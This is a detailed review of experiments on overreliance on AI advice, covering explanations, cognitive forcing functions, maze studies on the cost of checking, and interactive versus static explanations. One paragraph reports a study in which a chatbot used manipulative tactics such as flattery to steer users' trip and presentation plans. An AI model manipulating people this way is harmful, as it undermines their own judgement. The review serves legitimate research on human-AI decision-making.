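In an experiment with 316 people, the AI was wrong on 6 of 21 questions. On those questions, people chose the wrong exercises significantly more often when they saw only an explanation than when they got other kinds of help, including a recommendation with an explanation. They may have worked out which exercises the AI would have recommended and trusted that answer more because they had reached it themselves.

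The researchers also trained a program to choose the kind of help that would teach each person most. For people with low Need for Cognition, it most often chose explanations without recommendations. These people learned more than similar people helped by a program trained to maximise accuracy, but no more than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In a second experiment with 964 people, participants did not learn significantly more with the program trained for learning than with the one trained for accuracy. The explanation-only design is therefore less reliable for teaching people than the nutrition experiments suggest.

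### Teaching people without hiding the answer

People sometimes learn even when an AI gives them a recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose the best of seven exercises for each fictional character. They answered five questions alone, then fourteen with the AI's help, then five more alone. The AI always recommended an exercise and was right on ten of the fourteen questions.

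One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed every reason for recommending pilates. A contrastive explanation said that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates would do more for her flexibility. To write contrastive explanations, the researchers trained a model to predict which exercise people were likely to choose by mistake.

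After adjusting for how well people did at the start, those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of the final questions right, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had no AI. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant, but ordinary explanations were not significantly better than no AI. Need for Cognition made no significant difference to how much people learned from the contrastive explanations.

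The contrastive explanations were also static, and people learned more because of their content. But they still accepted 58% of the AI's wrong recommendations, the same share as people who saw ordinary explanations.

It is unclear why people learned here but not from the Meal Assistant's recommendations, since its explanations were also contrastive, in that they gave only the fact that separated the two meals. Naming a likely mistake may have made people notice that they were about to make it. Participants here also had fourteen questions to learn the same few considerations, whereas the Meal Assistant explained each concept only once. The researchers removed 172 of their 800 participants, including people who answered very quickly, so the results come from people who made some effort.

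Feedback may matter as well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies to see when people and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations were associated with better joint results when people also found out whether they had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. The studies differed in many other ways, so feedback may not have caused the difference. But the finding fits the nutrition experiments, where people learned from explanation feedback every time.

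Other recent studies support the idea that people learn when they still have to do some of the work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant. Their improvement depended more on how much of the reasoning they did themselves than on how often they asked for help. More capable or motivated people may do more of their own reasoning anyway, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), students taking notes understood the material better with an intermediate level of AI help than with full automation.

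### Doctors under pressure

Professionals may gain less from working out the answer themselves, especially when they have little time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians on simulated cases of badly injured children. The clinicians listened to a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a display collected the important facts. In others, once the report ended, the display also recommended what to do, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong.

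The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the facts and recommendations as with no AI. The facts alone did not significantly improve decisions, but the two displays did not differ significantly either. The recommendations may not explain the whole gap between the displays. Among answers that clinicians settled on before the report ended, 64% were right with the display that would later show a recommendation, compared with 55% with the facts alone. Neither display had recommended anything yet, so some of the difference was probably due to chance or to the cases themselves. Mastrianni and colleagues did not measure learning.

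*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also raises doubts about withholding recommendations from doctors. Physicians decided how to treat simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some saw a recommended treatment, while others saw information about several options without a recommendation. Of the 158 who commented on the AI's role, seven wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had seen a recommended treatment. Seven comments are thin evidence, but the researchers plausibly suggest that working through the options took effort the physicians could otherwise have put into thinking about the patient.

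## Making people think before they accept advice

When designers remove the recommendation, people lose advice that is usually right. Designers can instead keep the recommendation and interrupt people before they accept it. Such an interruption is called a cognitive forcing function.

Buçinca and colleagues took the idea from medicine, where misdiagnoses often come from biased reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. Hospitals can teach doctors about these biases in advance, or step in during diagnosis with a checklist, a pause called a diagnostic time-out, or a request to rule out an alternative. In the research that Buçinca and colleagues review, stepping in during diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching did.

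### Finding the carbohydrates

Their own experiment had 199 online participants. For each question, participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They picked the ingredient to remove from a list of about ten, then its replacement from another list of about ten. Guessing would find the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and the best complete swap 1% of the time.

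A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Given a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, for example, it might miss the rice and recommend replacing the broccoli. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and its top four replacements, with how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was. A careful reader could catch the mistake by noticing that rice was missing from the recognised ingredients.

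Two ordinary designs showed the recommendation and explanation straight away. One of them also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same explanation but changed when people saw it:

- **On demand:** people saw the recommendation and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- **Deciding first:** people answered alone, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer.
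- **Waiting:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the recommendation and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

Some participants also answered without any AI. Everyone used two designs, with twelve scored questions each, and the AI was wrong on three of the twelve.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
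| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the best complete swap | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **On all questions** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the best complete swap | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled how often people chose a right ingredient, but these people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The drop in overreliance from 64% to 48% applies only to the choice of ingredient. For the complete swap, overreliance went from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives designers no basis for choosing between the button, the early answer and the wait.

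Across all the questions, forcing was no better than ordinary explanations. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it probably made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, and Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the results the same way. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient on about 72% of questions with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing. On these rough figures, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a more accurate AI, forcing could still be worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does much more damage than rejecting a good one.

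### Reading the explanation or ignoring the AI

Buçinca and colleagues wanted forcing to make people engage with the explanations, but it may only have made them rely more on themselves. People did best on these questions without AI, so anything that weakened its influence would have improved their answers. With the on-demand design, people could finish without opening an explanation. Those who decided first could simply stick to their answer, and in the later nutrition experiments deciding first produced no learning. To tell which happened, researchers would need to test the same forcing designs with and without explanations, and this experiment had no version without them.

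People's mistakes suggest that they were at least selective about which advice they rejected. With forcing, the share of right ingredients rose by 19 percentage points, while the share of wrong ingredients other than the AI's choice barely changed (27% with ordinary explanations, 26% with forcing). If people had rejected the AI's advice at random and used their own judgement, many would have picked another wrong ingredient, since people working alone were right only about half the time. Instead, they seem to have rejected the advice mainly when they knew better, though they could have known better just from looking at the picture.

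*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) describes forcing as giving people explanatory information but withholding the decision, so that they have to engage with the information. This fits the explanation-only version of the Meal Assistant better than the three designs here, which always showed the explanation with the recommendation. The paper also criticizes the explanations for covering only the machine's choice. For example, a participant who suspected the rice would have found nothing about it on the screen.

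Experiments that changed the explanation itself provide more direct evidence for engagement. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) gave people a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, perhaps because people had to work out the missing part, or perhaps just because partial explanations are less convincing.

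As in the nutrition experiments, none of this required an interactive explanation.

### What people thought of it

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not find the task more difficult. On average, they liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences were not statistically significant.

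The experiment is well known for finding a trade-off between preference and performance, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. People who liked or trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong, and people who found the task harder were better at spotting the right ingredient on those questions. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs people liked least reduced overreliance most. The correlations don't quite show this, because a trusting person may like any AI system and also follow its mistakes, whichever design they use. It would be a mistake to make a tool unpleasant in the hope that its users will think harder.

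Unpopularity still matters if people can choose whether to use the tool. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects doctors and lawyers may accept extra effort when the stakes are high, but consumers will usually abandon a system that requires it. Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. A program would have to predict those cases, taking into account how uncertain the AI is and who is using it.

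The benefits may also be uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split the participants at the median score for Need for Cognition, and compared ordinary explanations with forcing on the questions where the AI was wrong:

| | High Need for Cognition | Low Need for Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% (not significant) |
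| Found the best complete swap | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (not significant) |

They warn that forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, and a change that is statistically significant in only one group may still be about the same size in both.

Only people with high Need for Cognition trusted and liked forcing significantly less than ordinary explanations, even though they seem to have gained the most from it. People less inclined to think hard rated the two about equally, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest that they might accept stricter forcing.

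### Six designs for choosing a meal

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared a wider range of designs. They asked 108 people to choose the better of two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants answered alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and then again with one of six additions, which 18 people tried each:

- a text explanation
- pictures with the foods labelled
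- confidence levels for the AI and for the participant
- a form on which participants entered both confidence levels themselves
- questions from the AI about the meals
- a chart of how often the AI and the participant had been right

Chen and colleagues class the last four as cognitive forcing, though nobody has to do anything in response to a percentage or a chart.

When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right by themselves. Displaying confidence levels significantly improved accuracy, whereas entering them by hand or seeing the AI's questions did not. But a language model produced the participant's confidence level, and its instructions included the correct answer, so the number may have hinted at it. It is also unclear whether explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues credit text explanations with better decisions in their abstract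 but credit labelled pictures in their results.

The study reports that several designs increased engagement. It measured engagement as a change between the phases of the task, not by recording what people read or thought about. For confidence levels, the figure was lower once people had the design (0.033) than when they had only the recommendation (0.183).

The questionnaires are also easy to misread. Before the study, participants rated the AI systems they already used, such as ChatGPT, and afterwards they rated the study's AI. In the group with text explanations, the average reliability rating was 4.7 out of 7 before and 5.6 after. This group therefore found the study's AI more reliable than the AI they were used to, but they might have done so without any explanations.

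Chen and colleagues also concluded that text explanations made the system more complex, because the complexity score went up. But their scale ran from 1 (very complex) to 7 (very simple), so the higher score meant that people found the system simpler. Trust fell significantly in one group, but the paper is inconsistent about which one. The drop is reported for the AI's questions in the text and for the performance chart in the table.

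The post-task ratings are more useful because Chen and colleagues assigned people to the designs at random, so they can compare the groups directly. People who had to enter confidence levels rated the system lower on usefulness and trust than people who read text explanations. They had done extra work without making significantly better decisions.

Every design may have been less effective because people saw it only after they had answered twice. One participant who entered confidence levels said they had already made up their mind by then.

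### Questions about the AI's reasoning

A 30-second wait gives people time to think but doesn't direct their attention to anything specific. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific prompts. It asked 214 people to review an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The AI showed its planned steps, followed by a draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

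One group had to pick a step and identify the assumption behind it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

People prompted to look for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those asked the what-if question accepted it most often. These two groups differed from each other by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the group without prompts. A badly chosen prompt may therefore be no better than none. Participants still rated the what-if question as more helpful, so their opinions were again an unreliable measure of what worked.

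A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite result. People who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly, compared with people who had no prompt. The analysis also implies that people judged flawed work more accurately than sound work, although the raw results show the reverse. The most likely explanation is that the researchers accidentally swapped right and wrong judgements in this analysis. If so, the analysis would be evidence that looking for assumptions helps.

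Warning people may work as well as forcing them to think. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery. Without protection, they followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%, and also making people write a response had no detectable further benefit. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

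An AI can also respond to people's reasoning after they have written it down. *AI help me think but for myself* compared an AI that built on people's own reasons for an investment decision with one that made recommendations. Building on their reasons led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better with how people were already thinking. The recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas, which helps those who have missed something in their own reasoning.

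Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mainly tested forcing within single sessions, so they don't know whether it preserves people's skills over time. The benefit of forcing could also wear off. A loan officer who has to wait 30 seconds before every recommendation might study the application during the first few waits and check her email during the rest. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing may have made people more inclined to defer to a machine, and links this to "alert fatigue" among doctors, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention.

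## Mazes and the cost of checking an explanation

A loan officer who skips a model's explanation may be making a sensible choice. Reading it takes effort, and if the model is usually right, reading it usually won't change her decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh effort against benefit in this way, often without being aware of it, and they tested the idea with mazes.

### Relying, checking or working alone

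Someone who gets a recommendation can accept it, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. Suppose a correct answer pays 10 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every recommendation earns 8 cents per question on average and takes no effort. Perfect checking earns the full 10 cents, so it is worthwhile only if the person would do it for less than 2 cents. If a correct answer pays 30 cents, accepting every recommendation earns 24 cents, and checking is worthwhile if the person would do it for less than 6 cents.

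Working alone is even harder to justify. In pilot tests for the maze studies, people without help were right 83.5% of the time. At 10 cents per maze, they would earn 8.35 cents on average, so working alone is better than relying on the AI only if solving a maze takes less than 0.35 cents' worth of effort.

An explanation can change this calculation by making the AI's recommendation easier to check. Suppose solving a maze takes 4 cents' worth of effort. A person who checks every recommendation still has to solve the 20% of mazes that the AI gets wrong, which takes an average of 0.8 cents' worth of effort per maze. She stands to gain 2 cents, so checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.2 cents' worth of effort. Following a route drawn on the maze might take half a cent's worth, so she gains by checking. Following a written list of every turn might take 3 cents' worth, so she does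 better to accept the recommendation unchecked.

The same arithmetic suggests that people will check a more accurate AI less often. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking its answer to a 10-cent question perfectly earns a person at most half a cent on average. Someone who sensibly accepts every answer has an overreliance of 100%, however accurate the AI is, so high overreliance is not always a sign of poor judgement.

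### Five studies with mazes

In the experiments, online workers saw a maze with four exits and had to find the one that connected to the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right for about 80% of the mazes. Participants got feedback on the practice mazes but not on the test mazes. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

The basic explanation was a coloured line from the start to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. Other versions gave the route as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), stopped the line at the wall, or turned it blue from the wall onwards. All of these explanations were static.

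The paper shows overreliance in charts and reports the differences between conditions as log-odds. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, an earlier account of some of the same experiments, gave further coefficients. Together they imply roughly these rates for a typical person and maze:

| Maze size | Explanation | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | None | Under 1% |
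| | Coloured path | Under 1% |
| 25 × 25 | None | 20% |
| | Coloured path | 9% |
| 50 × 50 | None | 67% |
| | Written directions | 65% |
| | Coloured path | 27% |
| | Path that stops at the wall | 7% |
| | Path that turns blue at the wall | 0% (observed average) |

Study 1 varied the size of the maze. Half of its 340 participants saw only a recommendation, and the other half also saw the coloured path. In the largest mazes, the path greatly reduced overreliance. It also made people more accurate, according to an unplanned analysis. Lower overreliance does not always mean higher accuracy, because someone who sees the path go through a wall can reject the recommendation and then guess among the other three exits.

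The researchers had also predicted, in a plan registered before the study, that the path would help in the medium mazes. The estimate went in that direction, but the data were also compatible with no effect, so the results did not support the prediction. A chart caption in the 2022 account reports an improvement from the path in the medium mazes too, but the analysis in the same paper contradicts this. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much work.

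In the small mazes, hardly anyone accepted a wrong exit, with or without the path. Vasconcelos and colleagues count this as a replication of earlier experiments in which explanations had no effect. But overreliance here was already too low for explanations to reduce it much, unlike in the carbohydrate experiment, so we can learn little from the small mazes about why explanations failed there.

Study 2 gave written directions to 170 new participants and compared them with the people who had seen the coloured path in Study 1. In both medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about five times as high with written directions as with the path. People who read the directions did no better than those who got no explanation. The two groups took part at different times, so the comparison is slightly weaker than a fully randomised one, but the difference is large.

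This result bears on the idea that people ignore explanations because they are static. The path and the directions described the same route, and neither responded to the user. Presentation still made a big difference, apparently because it changed how much work the explanation took to check.

Study 3 tested how far overreliance could fall. In it, 16 people saw the path stop at the wall and 15 saw it turn blue. Nobody in the second group accepted a wrong exit, but each person saw only three wrong recommendations, or about 45 decisions in total. The blue line also came close to telling people that the AI had made a mistake. A real system that could detect its own illegal moves could look for another route instead of explaining them.

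In **Study 4**, 114 people working on large mazes earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. By the reasoning above, perfect checking was worth at most 0.2 cents per maze at the low rate and 10 cents at the high rate. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 2.5 times as high at the low rate. The coloured path had a larger effect, with odds about 12 times as high for people who did not see it.

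Study 4 is the best evidence that people choose how carefully to check. In the other studies, a clearer explanation may have helped people who were already trying. In Study 4, a higher reward changed people's behaviour whether or not they had an explanation. But everyone worked at both reward levels, so some people may have saved their effort for the better-paid half.

**Study 5** measured how much 76 people valued explanations. They chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's recommendation and earning fewer credits, starting at 50, for doing it with an explanation too. The lower offer changed after each of five choices to find the amount at which the person valued both options equally. If that amount was 75 credits, the explanation was worth 25 to them.

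Participants valued the coloured path at about 27 credits in medium mazes and 10 in small ones. A separate group valued the path at about 25 credits and written directions at 7. The ranking fits the theory, but the exact values are doubtful. Under the formula printed in the paper, someone who accepted 50 credits and then 25 would next get an offer of 37.5 rather than a lower one, though this may only be a misprint.

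In the largest mazes, people who enjoy effortful thinking responded to the path no differently from others. In the medium mazes, an unplanned analysis suggested that the path helped them less than it helped others, perhaps because they were already checking.

### Why explanations failed in earlier experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations often failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. Their main example is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an experiment with more than 1,600 participants. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered questions from the LSAT, a reasoning test for applicants to US law schools.

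Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations could help a person and an AI do better together than either did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In earlier studies, the AI had usually been much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would have improved their results. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

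Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and one or two sentences of argument for the LSAT. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

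The effort of checking could explain this. Participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlights could not save them much work. An LSAT question took about a minute, but testing the AI's argument meant going back to the passage and reasoning it through, which is most of the work of answering the question. When Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of comments on how people had used the AI, only 17 people described using the explanations to check it. On the LSAT, 2% did.

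The payments also gave people little reason to work through the LSAT questions. A right answer paid 30 cents. Ignoring the bonuses for high overall scores, someone who accepted every recommendation would have earned an average of 19.5 cents per question, while someone working alone with the 67% accuracy that Bansal and colleagues saw in a pilot test would have earned 20.1 cents. A minute of hard reasoning would therefore have earned only 0.6 cents more than accepting the recommendation.

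But the effort of checking an explanation does not account for everything Bansal and colleagues found. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, whereas an explanation that isn't worth checking should make no difference. For the LSAT, one of the researchers had written an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and good arguments for wrong answers probably persuaded some people. On the book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes for themselves, explanations of its answer improved accuracy by 5% when it was wrong.

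Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret cognitive forcing in terms of cost, since a compulsory wait makes relying on the AI less convenient. This is plausible, but they already knew the results when they proposed it, as they did with their interpretation of Bansal and colleagues' results.

Their own first attempts to test the theory also failed. Before the mazes, they registered two studies in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia, sometimes with the AI's answer highlighted as an explanation. They stopped both early because the explanations did not seem to have a large effect. The longer passages may still have been too easy. In one of the studies, at least 17 of the 57 people who had five paragraphs and no highlights mentioned skimming, scanning or searching the text. The researchers then moved to mazes, which they could make much harder, so the maze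 results show that an explanation can reduce overreliance, but not how often it will.

### What a person can check an explanation against

Mazes are unusual because any line from the start to a wrong exit has to cross a wall, which makes every mistake visible. The AI does the slow work of searching for a route, and a person can check that route by following the line.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation in this way. They compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check. For a single decision, it matters less whether the explanation is faithful to the model. An AI could find a route by one method and justify it by another, and the person could still check the route.

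To support this argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed an explanation producing that benefit. In three of those, people and AI together did do better than either alone, but they also did so without explanations.

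The match is neat enough to raise some doubt, since Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations were verifiable. They also count a study of quiz questions among the five successes, although an earlier paper they wrote with Bansal and others listed it as a case where the AI would have done better alone. Still, the pattern gives some reason to question whether explanations need to be interactive, because only two of the five successes used interactive ones.

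A feature attribution usually gives people much less to check. The loan officer sees that debt took 25 points off the applicant's score. She can look up whether he really owes $11,000, but she can't check whether 25 points is too many the way she could check whether a path through a maze crosses a wall. Fok and Weld describe two ways in which such explanations mislead people. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, so the person misses the error, or a bad reason for a right answer, so the person rejects good advice. Occasionally the flaw is obvious, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Even then, the doctor has to make the diagnosis without the AI's help.

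When a loan officer decides, the right answer may not exist yet. Fok and Weld imagine two applicants with identical details and the same AI recommendation, one of whom repays while the other defaults. The officer could not tell from any explanation who would default, yet by the usual measure the same decision would be overreliance in one case and not in the other. Fok and Weld would prefer to judge people by whether they follow the AI when it is likely to outperform them.

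The officer can check the recommendation more conclusively if the bank's policy defines the right answer. Suppose the policy is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed a fifth of their income. If the explanation quotes debts of $11,000 and an income of $45,000, she can confirm with one division that the applicant is over the limit. She then knows that the recommendation follows the policy, but not whether the policy is good.

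### Tests beyond the maze

Later experiments support the view that explanations help when people have something to check them against. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 participants to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five, such as physician or surgeon. Everyone saw an AI's recommendation, and about half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it.

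The researchers measured how hard each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8. It is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.25 if 80% agree, and 1 if people split evenly among the five professions.

Highlights reduced overreliance for the easy biographies. The effect disappeared as the biographies got harder, and for the hardest ones the highlights may have increased overreliance. In the maze study, by contrast, explanations helped only with the hardest mazes. The two tasks are hard for different reasons. A hard maze takes a lot of work, but anyone who does the work can find the one correct exit. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, and it is hard because two professions seem to fit.

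In the easy cases, people already knew the answer, so a highlight on an irrelevant word could confirm that the AI had made a mistake, but in the hard cases they had nothing to compare the highlights with. If the result holds for other tasks, feature attributions will help least with the decisions people most want advice on. The evidence comes from only 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, so the study needs repeating with a larger set.

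The network and spelling tasks in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also let people test a suggestion themselves. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in these tasks, but full ones reduced it more. If people mainly needed a gap in the explanation to make them think, the partial ones should have worked better. The result makes more sense if full explanations made the suggestions quicker to check.

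Professionals work under different constraints. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who did not have time to examine feature-based explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical tests. Their request was reasonable, because clinicians who do not have time to check each recommendation need to know how often the tool is right and for which patients it tends to fail.

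In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Vasconcelos says developers have few kinds of explanation that are much easier to check than the task is to do. Interactive displays might help if they let people go straight to the step they doubt. But Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations often take more time and effort to use, which could cancel out the saving.

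## Interactive and static explanations compared on the same task

The idea that people ignore explanations because they are static rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A static explanation gives its reader nothing to do.
2. People who do nothing process little of what they see.
3. An interactive explanation gives people something to do.
4. People with an interactive explanation should therefore think harder about it and understand the system better.

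The evidence for the second step comes mostly from teaching. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) is about lessons in which students manipulate a model and watch it respond. It cites research in science and maths education where students gained more from such models than from static ones. *Assessing Post-hoc Explainability of the BKT Algorithm* (Zhou, Sheng and Howley, 2020) cites an online course in which students who did interactive activities with feedback learned much more than those who only had material such as videos and text. The feedback may explain part of that gap, since people in the nutrition experiments learned from a static sentence when it came as feedback on their answer.

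Other supporters of interaction value it more for the information it gives people than for keeping them busy. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) describes a static explanation as a one-way conversation that may not tell people enough to understand the AI's predictions. Abdul and colleagues had earlier proposed letting people explore a system's behaviour freely, and Weld and Bansal had proposed letting them ask for more detail. If interaction helps because it gives people information that the chart lacks, a static explanation with the same information might work just as well.

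The first step of the argument is doubtful because the static explanations in the nutrition and maze experiments gave people something to work out or check. The third step may also fail, because people can leave a slider alone. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, 15 students thought aloud while using static and interactive explanations. Some used the interactive controls only when prompted, while others played with them so much that the sessions ran long. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used the controls on the first few cases to find out where the AI's prediction changed, then stopped because they had learned what they needed.

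### An algorithm for university admissions

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest support for interaction. The researchers asked 199 people online to study an algorithm that used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to sort applicants for a master's degree into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept.

Some participants could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. In both groups, some people also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

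Everyone then answered 12 questions about the algorithm, such as which of two test scores an applicant should raise to improve their chances. Some questions concerned attributes with hidden names, so that people could not fall back on the assumption that better grades help. The paper's coefficients imply these averages:

| Explanation | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
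| Static | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static with bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive with bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that people with interactive explanations gave about two more correct answers than people with static ones. That number matches their figures only if they counted the control group as static. Without the control group, the gain was 1.8 answers for people without a bar chart and 1.5 for people with one. These gains are still substantial, and larger than the gain from adding the bar chart. People with the interactive versions also rated their own understanding slightly higher, but they did not trust the algorithm any more or less.

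People who could edit an applicant also had access to more information, so the result does not show that they learned more because they had something to do. To find out whether a hidden attribute mattered, they could change it alone, whereas someone scrolling through fixed applicants needed to find two who differed in that attribute and little else. The paper also describes people using the interfaces to answer the quiz. If the interface stayed open during the quiz, people with editable applicants could have entered the applicant from a question and read off the decision.

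Participants did not have to make admission decisions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people who understood the algorithm better would have caught more of its mistakes.

### Holding the information equal

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, argue that many comparisons of interactive and static explanations don't isolate the effect of control, because the interactive version also gives people more information. They tried to vary only how much control people had.

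In their experiment, 64 students of technical subjects spent 30 minutes studying a model with five numerical inputs, labelled A to E, and a yes-or-no output. Only A, B and C affected the output. The letters stood for nothing, so students could not guess the answer from what they knew about the world.

Students picked from ten cases and pressed a button to get ten counterfactual explanations, each showing changes that would flip the output. They could ask for new sets as often as they liked. The three groups differed in who controlled which inputs the program was more likely to change. One group had fixed settings. For another, the program chose the settings at random each time. The third group used sliders to make a change to each input more or less likely, or to rule it out.

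| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases selected plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but understood the model no better. They also found the task more demanding and frustrating, and felt they understood the model less. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Kölmel and colleagues had expected the random settings to produce the best understanding, because students would see varied explanations without operating anything, but they did not.

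The test included three forward-simulation questions with two possible answers each. All the groups seem to have averaged between 2.3 and 2.5 correct, compared with 1.5 for guessing. (The paper's table gives these averages for a set of only two questions, so it probably has two rows the wrong way round.)

Students with sliders ruled out inputs more than twice as often as the random settings did, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as a way to simplify the task. They also suggest that students with fixed settings may have overestimated their understanding because they saw less of the model's complexity. But those students did just as well on the test, so students with sliders may instead have underestimated their own understanding.

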